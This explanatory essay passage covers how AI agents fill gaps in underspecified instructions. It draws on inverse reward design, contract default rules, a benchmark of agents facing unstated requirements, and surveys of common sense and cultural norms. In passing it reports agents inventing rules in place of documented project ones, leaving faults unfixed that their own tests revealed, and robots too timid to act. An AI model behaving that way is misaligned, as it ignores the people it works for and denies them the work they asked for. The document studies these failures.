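Robot designers can overlook things too. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favors reaching the gold quickly and avoiding grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava. Because the reward function has no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

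Their method treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, in the way that a pragmatic listener treats a sentence. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The robot reasons as follows:

1. It works out how it would behave in Alice's test environment if it followed her stated reward.
2. For each set of weights that Alice might really have, it calculates how good that behaviour would be.
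3. It compares this with the behaviour that other reward functions would have produced there. The better Alice's choice looks by comparison, the more probable those weights become.
4. It plans with the whole range of weights that are still plausible.

Steps 2 and 3 use the formula

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a possible set of true weights, φ is the average features of the behaviour in the test environment, and β is how reliably Alice chooses a good reward function. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ) over all the reward functions she could have written, each with its own φ.

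Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice's test environment has two routes to the gold. One takes 5 moves, 4 of them on grass, and the other takes 7 moves on dirt. Each move subtracts 1 point. Alice either dislikes grass, which subtracts another point per grass square, or doesn't mind it. She can write a reward that leads to either route, and she writes the one that leads to the dirt. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route scores −7 and the grass route −9, so with β at 1 she chooses the dirt reward 88% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the scores are −7 and −5, and she chooses it 12% of the time. A robot that initially thought the two cases equally likely is now 88% sure that she dislikes grass.

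Neither route crosses lava, so Alice's choice is equally probable whatever she thinks of lava, and the robot's belief about her opinion of it doesn't change. A literal reading of her reward function would give lava a weight of zero, but here the robot treats the weight as unknown.

A robot that is uncertain about lava can still drive into it. Suppose the gold is worth 20 points, each move loses one point, the route through one square of lava takes 5 moves, and the detour takes 9. If the robot thinks −50, 0 and +50 are equally likely weights for lava, their average is zero. The direct route then scores 15 on average and the detour 11, so a robot that maximises its average score drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. In the worst case the direct route scores −35, so the robot takes the detour.

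The result of planning for the worst case depends on how the robot measures each feature. Suppose, for example, that the designer of the box-carrying robot tested it in an empty hallway, so the weight on vases could be −50, 0 or +50. As before, the careful route scores 48 and the short cut 51, not counting the vase.

| What the robot counts | Careful route, worst case | Short cut, worst case | Route it takes |
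|---|---|---|---|
| Vases broken | 48 | 1 | Careful |
| Vases standing | −2 | 51 | Short cut |
| Change in standing vases since the start | 48 | 1 | Careful |

A robot that counts standing vases can't rule out that the instructor hates them, so it breaks the vase to be safe. Measuring changes from the starting state solves this. The starting state is one of three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried. In their experiments, comparing with the average features in the designer's test environment worked best. That would be a mistake in this hallway, because the test environment contained no vases and a robot trying to match it would get rid of this one. The researchers expected the right reference point to depend on the situation.

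The tests used small grid worlds. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the new map was lava. The robot that used the method entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. In another test, two sensors had always agreed on the designer's map, but on the new map one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. The literal robot could head for these squares, while the robot that used the method headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

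The method also worked when the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did much worse when the stated reward relied on a program that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot suffered because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour based on the sorted squares, and also work out how uncertain that sum was. The researchers chose the stated rewards themselves or drew them at random, without involving human designers, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the method assumes.

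Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised the most obvious objection, that such a robot is too timid. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but also a giant pot of gold that nobody told it about. In the hallway, it would not use a trolley left there, even if the trolley halved the time.

The researchers expected that the robot would have to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea with a system that asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should reveal the most about what the designer wants. It performed substantially better than the original method in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, which the robot then combines.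 Both approaches give the robot more evidence, but if designers judge a reward function by the behaviour it produces in environments without lava, their answers won't reveal what they think of lava.

### How contracts deal with gaps

People who sign contracts also face situations nobody anticipated, and they manage without the excessive caution of robots. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the robot that knocks over the vase with a human worker whose contract pays only for each box she carries. If a vase appears in her path after she is hired, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases.

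They explained this by arguing that her contract includes *implied terms* as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel guilty. If the two sides disagree about what the contract implies, a court can decide. Both sides know this when they sign, so the employer doesn't have to anticipate hazards like the vase, and the worker doesn't have to fear absurd demands, such as having to finish the job after her employer has locked her out.

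Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill the gaps. Economists also study who should have the authority to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In the case of the flooded room, the instructor would normally have that authority, which gives the agent a reason to report the water before making elaborate plans of its own.

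Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that giving robots a fixed list of implied terms was as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The boxes a robot is carrying might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, in which case nobody would care if it broke a vase on the way. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. They concluded that a robot needs a human worker's ability to predict what the people around it would condemn.

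A robot also needs an incentive to avoid actions that people would judge wrong. Fines and a bad reputation deter people because people have interests of their own, and it is hard to see how such penalties could apply to a machine. A worker's guilt has a closer equivalent, since a designer can make the robot subtract points for any action it predicts people would judge wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether robots would need something like courts for cases they can't resolve.

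The comparison is an argument about what to build, offered without a test. It also slightly overstates how useful contracts are as a model. A court usually rules after the damage is done and can award money for a broken vase, but an agent in the hallway has to make its prediction beforehand, often within seconds.

### Requirements that the user doesn't know about

Asking the instructor doesn't help if the instructor doesn't know the answer. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, TiGanEval, around such cases. In their paper's running example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that just follows the request will charge customers twice. If the agent reads the logs first, it can make sure that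 each order is charged exactly once.

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as designing a machine-learning experiment. Each has five requirements, which a program checks. An AI system created the tasks from fully specified ones, and human experts then reviewed and repaired them. The experts made sure that an agent could discover every requirement from the project's files, from records of past runs or by experiment, and that no file stated any requirement outright.

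The user is a language model playing a person who understands only part of the problem and may be wrong about its cause. If a delivery fails, the user sees one consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new message about it. The agent can deliver its work up to four times. It can also ask questions, but the user answers "I do not know" when the person wouldn't know the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In the *full* version, the instruction stated all five requirements. In the *partial* version, the user gave an incomplete instruction, and the researchers told the model to treat the user's messages as evidence and investigate the project. In the *literal* version, the user gave the same incomplete instruction, but the researchers told the model to do only what the user explicitly asked. The table shows how often the eight strongest of the twelve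 models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full | Partial, first delivery | Partial, up to four deliveries | Literal, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 3.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 18.8% |
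| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 6.3% |

With the incomplete instruction, success on the first delivery fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts an agent that meets four of five requirements as a failure. The average share of requirements that the models met fell by less, between 23 and 43 points.

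Telling a model to investigate helped. The share of requirements that models met on the first delivery was 16 to 34 points higher in the partial version than in the literal version. The literal version is an artificial comparison, because its prompt forbids the model from fixing even obvious problems the user hasn't mentioned.

Feedback solved only part of the problem. After a complaint, the eight models met the requirement behind it by their next delivery 37% to 59% of the time. They met at most 17.6% of the remaining requirements before the user complained about them. Often they fixed the specific problem the user reported but missed the general rule behind it. In one task, the user complained that a program had failed to release a network connection after reading a response. The full instruction required the program to close the response exactly once, whether the reading finished, failed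 or stopped halfway, so an agent that fixed only the reported case would still fail the test.

Planning first did not help either. Liu and colleagues required three of the models to investigate and write a plan before editing anything. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate stayed at 3.1%, Kimi-K3's fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek's fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. These drops are only two or three tasks each, but the share of requirements met also fell by more than 11 points for both Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek. The models tended to stop exploring too early and then carry out a plan that covered only part of the job.

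The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts at the partial version, by all twelve models, and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Invented a rule in place of one that the project documents | 25 |
| Ran a test that showed the problem, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
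| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had been working | 4 |
| Broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 of the 100 attempts, are all ways of mishandling evidence. In nearly half of all attempts, the agent either overrode a documented project rule or didn't fix a fault that its own test had shown. More access to information would not have helped much in those cases. The breakdowns came disproportionately from the four small models, which also did badly with full instructions.

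Two models can use the same evidence very differently, as one task shows. A user called Marek wants a nightly check for unexpected changes to his company's servers, and his message states one of the five requirements. GPT-5.6-Luna's first delivery met only that one. After Marek complained that a single continuing problem appeared as several open records, Luna went back to the project's past records and corrected this. The correction also met a requirement that no message ever mentioned, about problems that go away and come back. By the fourth delivery, Luna had met all five. GPT-5.6-Sol's first delivery met two. Sol then fixed the symptom Marek reported without satisfying the rule behind it, and eventually delivered the same work twice more.

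These results don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because Liu and colleagues designed the first instructions to be badly incomplete. In 39% of the tasks, the instructions cover none of the five requirements; in 50% they cover one, and in 11% they cover two. The simulated user reports one problem at a time, whereas a real user might notice three at once or change their mind. The eight strongest models came from OpenAI and Chinese companies, so the tests don't cover the best models from Anthropic or Google. The researchers report no scores for human engineers, so it isn't clear how many requirements a competent person would have found.

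TiGanEval also guarantees that the answer is somewhere in the project. The agent in the flooded room has only some of the information it needs. It can see the water and knows that water ruins cardboard, but nothing in the room shows whether the instructor would rather have the boxes in the hallway or on the bed. Unlike TiGanEval's user, the instructor can say which as soon as the agent reports the flood.

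## Whose common sense fills the gaps

Suppose the person carrying the boxes has just come in from a muddy garden. In some homes, visitors take off their shoes at the door without being asked, while in others nobody would think of it. People in both kinds of home say "Take these boxes to the spare room", and think their own rule is too obvious to mention. An agent new to the house has to fill the gap with somebody else's expectations.

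### How much people agree

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured how widely people share the beliefs they consider obvious. They collected 4,407 short claims from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, AI databases and people they asked directly. They recruited 2,046 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked each person whether they agreed with 50 random claims and whether they thought most other people would.

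A claim's score combines the answers to the two questions. If p is the share of people who agree with the claim, then

consensus = 2 × |p − 0.5|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. *Awareness* is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The claim's *commonsensicality* is

√(consensus × awareness)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that a country's leader needs experience, and 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. Consensus is 0.73 and awareness is 0.95, so the score is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that 80% of success is showing up, so that claim could not have scored more than 0.38 even if everyone had predicted the majority correctly.

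An agent that guesses what an instructor left unstated will often be wrong if consensus is low, and instructors with low awareness don't realise they need to state their preferences. A householder who knows that most people keep their shoes on will ask visitors to remove them, but one who thinks everybody removes them will say nothing.

Plain factual claims, such as that triangles have three sides, scored highest. *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press summary of the study, reports that at least 75% of respondents rated about 44% of the claims as common sense, and everyone agreed on only 6.6%. About 23 people saw each claim, so a larger sample would probably have agreed unanimously on even fewer.

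Age, education and politics made little difference to how commonsensical a person was, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, but people who were better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher. The scores measure how often people matched the majority, so similar scores don't show that old and young people depart from the majority on the same claims.

Whiting and Watts also measured how many claims a group of people share. Nobody could judge all 4,407, so they trained a model to predict the missing answers, according to *Commonsensicality*, an article from their laboratory, CSSLab. They then looked for groups whose members gave the same answers to the same claims. Liu (2024) reports in a set of reading-group slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, that in a sample of 50 claims, only about 8% of people shared a quarter of them, and almost nobody shared half. Liu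 adds that these figures are probably too high because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

The share of people who hold every belief in a set falls quickly as the set grows, because each added belief excludes a few more people. Suppose that 95% of households hold each of 20 unstated rules, and that holding one rule doesn't make a household more likely to hold another. Only 0.95^20, or 36%, hold all 20. An agent that follows the majority on every rule will be right about any given rule in 95% of households, but will get at least one rule wrong in nearly two thirds of them.

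People could agree much more about household matters, such as how to treat a vase, than they did about the claims in the study, because many of those claims were aphorisms or political statements.

### The same questions for language models

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) put the two questions to 35 language models. They scored each model on how often its answer matched the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the human participants. Twenty-five models scored below the human median. Larger models in the same family tended to score higher, but Flan-T5-XXL, a small, old model, scored about the same as a version of GPT-4.

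People had an advantage because their own answers defined the majority, but another scoring method that accounted for this gave similar results. The models ranged from early ones such as Flan-T5 to GPT-5, so the ranking is a poor guide to models released in late 2026.

An agent also needs to know which expectations people dispute. To test whether models know this, the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then calculated each claim's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the human score. The highest correlation was 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, which is probably too low a target because each half supplied only about 12 ratings per claim.

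Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5. Nguyen and colleagues also found that many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even for claims that divided people. An agent that does this might be as confident about shoes as about the vase, and so ask about neither.

The same doubts apply to tests of common sense. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a high score may show only that a model's judgments match those of the person who wrote the answers. They cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a test's labels. *Implicit Intelligence* had experts validate its scenarios, but experts' common sense may also differ from other people's.

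### Expectations in 90 societies

Whiting and Watts studied one country, while Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Participants rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of 10 situations. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits their ability to pick favourable results afterwards.

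Societies whose morality was more individualistic tended to be more permissive in general, and especially about behaviour people consider vulgar. But they were less permissive about behaviour that has bad consequences in a particular situation. An agent therefore can't adapt to a new country by becoming stricter or more relaxed about everything.

Norms had also become more permissive overall since a survey twenty years earlier, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The decades of text used to train a language model will include a good deal about rules that people no longer follow.

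A follow-up study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), asked four models to predict each society's average ratings. The second column of the table compares the spread of the models' estimates across societies with the spread in the survey. The third shows how well the models identified which societies were more or less accepting of a behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

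| Model | Size of differences, compared with the survey | Average correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models made societies look too similar, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

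Most of the people surveyed were students, but that doesn't seem to explain the errors. In the societies with enough students to check, students' average ratings were almost identical to the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its predictions.

The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society, which is closer to what happens when someone gives an agent an instruction. Three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

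### Where a model's defaults come from

A language model learns first from text, and writers leave out the obvious just as people giving instructions do. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, pointed out that the word "murdered" was more common in web text than "breathed". A program that estimated how often things happen from how often people mention them would rank murder as more common than breathing.

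Researchers later tested whether language models had this problem. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models were better than simple word counts at recognising common events that people rarely mention, but overestimated how often very rare events happen. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik et al., 2021) found that the colours models associated with everyday objects were closer to how text describes those objects than to how people see them. The models in both studies were far smaller than today's.

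Current models may still show some reporting bias. The four models that estimated norms were best at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, and much worse on talking and reading a newspaper. Few people write about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

By this reasoning, training text should give models evidence that people don't want their vases broken. A vase is most likely to appear in a story when somebody breaks it, and the story will usually include somebody else being upset. A household rule that everyone follows without complaint leaves much less evidence in text.

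Developers then train the model on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This kind of training can turn a modest preference among raters into something the model always does. If 60% of raters prefer a bulleted list, a model trained to maximise average approval will do best by always writing one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that such training is why models gave extreme answers to claims that divided people, though they did not test this.

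Finally, developers write down how the model should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to "unstated standards". In one of its examples, a user asks Claude to fix one bug. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider "not just the literal wording" of an instruction but also the intent and context behind it.

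Under these policies, a model should look for unstated standards, but the policies can't list the standards of a particular home or company. To identify them, the model still depends on its training, the context and whatever it can find out.

### Sixty requirements that prompts left out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's defaults match what a developer wants in three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They drew up 20 requirements for each task, using published prompts, a language model's suggestions and the mistakes of smaller models. They kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important, so the list includes some that the other two did not pick.

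Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so the researchers could compare results for each requirement when it was stated and when it was not. Automatic checks determined whether each answer met each requirement, and they matched a human judge's verdicts 95.6% of the time. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all released between May 2024 and January 2025.

When the prompt left out a requirement, accuracy on that requirement was 22.6 points lower on average. The table shows how often a model met an unstated requirement reliably, meaning in at least 98% of its answers.

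| Type of requirement | Reliably met when unstated |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format, such as avoiding special characters | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some cases, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |
| Suggested by a language model | 40.0% |
| Based on smaller models' mistakes | 21.5% |

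Yang and colleagues think models do well on format because model developers have already trained them on such widely shared preferences. Prompt writers seem to ask for things that models would do anyway, since models met nearly two thirds of the requirements from published prompts without being given them.

The result for conditional requirements is worse than it looks, because the automatic check counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply to the request. A model could therefore pass on every trip with good weather and still fail to reach 98% because it left out the warning when it was needed.

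The overall figure of 41.1% depends on the mix of requirements. About 42% of them came from mistakes smaller models had made, so the researchers partly selected for things that models get wrong. With two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the figure was 25.1%.

Defaults can also change without warning. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, accuracy on unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A developer who hadn't written that requirement down would have had no particular reason to check it.

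Reading a few answers is unlikely to reveal such a problem. If r is the share of requests to which a requirement applies, v the share of those in which the model violates it, and n the chance that the developer notices, then the number of answers the developer must read to find the problem with probability s is

N = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − r × v × n)

If a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation, then r × v × n is 0.1. The developer has to read 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

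Stating every requirement, the obvious remedy, caused other failures. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to a beginner and describing how it handles errors. Others were met less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 points.

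Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for the best set of requirements to state. It raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by an average of 3.8% and cut the length of the prompts by more than 40%, often by dropping requirements that the model already met. But the model's next version may stop meeting the dropped requirements. The researchers recommend testing every known requirement after each update, whether or not the prompt states it.

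They report that their findings also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. There is no similar measurement for the models of late 2026, which may well cope better with long lists. But their defaults are still far from complete, as TiGanEval showed by testing models much newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions that left out what a project required.

### Three ways to fill a gap

Courts have long had to decide what happens when a contract doesn't mention something. The rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise is a *default rule*. A court can choose the term that most people would have wanted, or try to work out what these particular parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, argued that courts should sometimes instead choose a term that at least one party would dislike, so that this party has a reason to speak up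 beforehand. They called this a *penalty default*.

Under American sales law, for example, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The parties can easily write down how many tonnes they want, while a court could only guess.

Another example is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a broken shaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under this rule, a mill owner with a lot at stake has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

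An agent can follow similar policies. If it fills gaps with what the *majority expects*, most instructors get what they want without stating it. The main objection is that everyone else has to state their preferences, and many of them don't know they are in a minority.

The size of this problem depends on how many people disagree and how likely they are to say so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of households want shoes off. Mud on the carpet costs them 10 points, and mentioning shoes costs anyone 1 point. If k is the share of these households that remember to mention it, an agent that keeps its shoes on unless told otherwise costs the average household

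0.2 × [k × 1 + (1 − k) × 10]

An agent that waits at the door until someone tells it what to do costs every household 1 point.

| Shoes-off households that speak up (k) | Follow the majority | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0% | 2 | 1 |

Waiting is better if fewer than about 56% of the shoes-off households would speak up. If only 1% of households wanted shoes off, the loss from following the majority would be at most 0.1, and following it would always be better. This is why an agent should walk round the vase without asking, and why it needs to know which expectations people dispute.

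An agent can instead follow *the individual's own history*. This suits people with unusual preferences, who may have to explain them only once, and models have had some success learning household habits from past behaviour. But a new household has no history, and an agent's own defaults can distort the record. If the agent has kept its shoes on for ten visits and the householder has been too polite to complain, the householder will appear to have agreed to it.

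The third policy is to *make the better-informed party speak*. An agent might refuse to delete any file that the user hasn't named. No files are lost while it waits, and it learns what the user wants. The main objection is that this only works if the informed party knows the rule and realises there is something to say. The mill owner knew that the mill was idle, but might not have known the law. A party to a contract may discover the default only after losing money. Some scholars, including Eric Posner in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), also doubt that courts use such rules much.

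Sometimes the agent is better informed than the instructor. The householder knows the rule about shoes, but only the agent has seen the water in the spare room, so the same principle requires the agent to mention the water.

Unlike a court, an agent can also announce its default before anyone suffers from it. Saying "I'll keep my shoes on unless you'd rather I didn't" takes a few seconds, needs no answer from a household that doesn't mind, and reminds others of a rule they had thought too obvious to mention. Doing this for every rule would be a nuisance, so the agent has to save such remarks for matters on which households differ and a wrong guess would cause serious problems.
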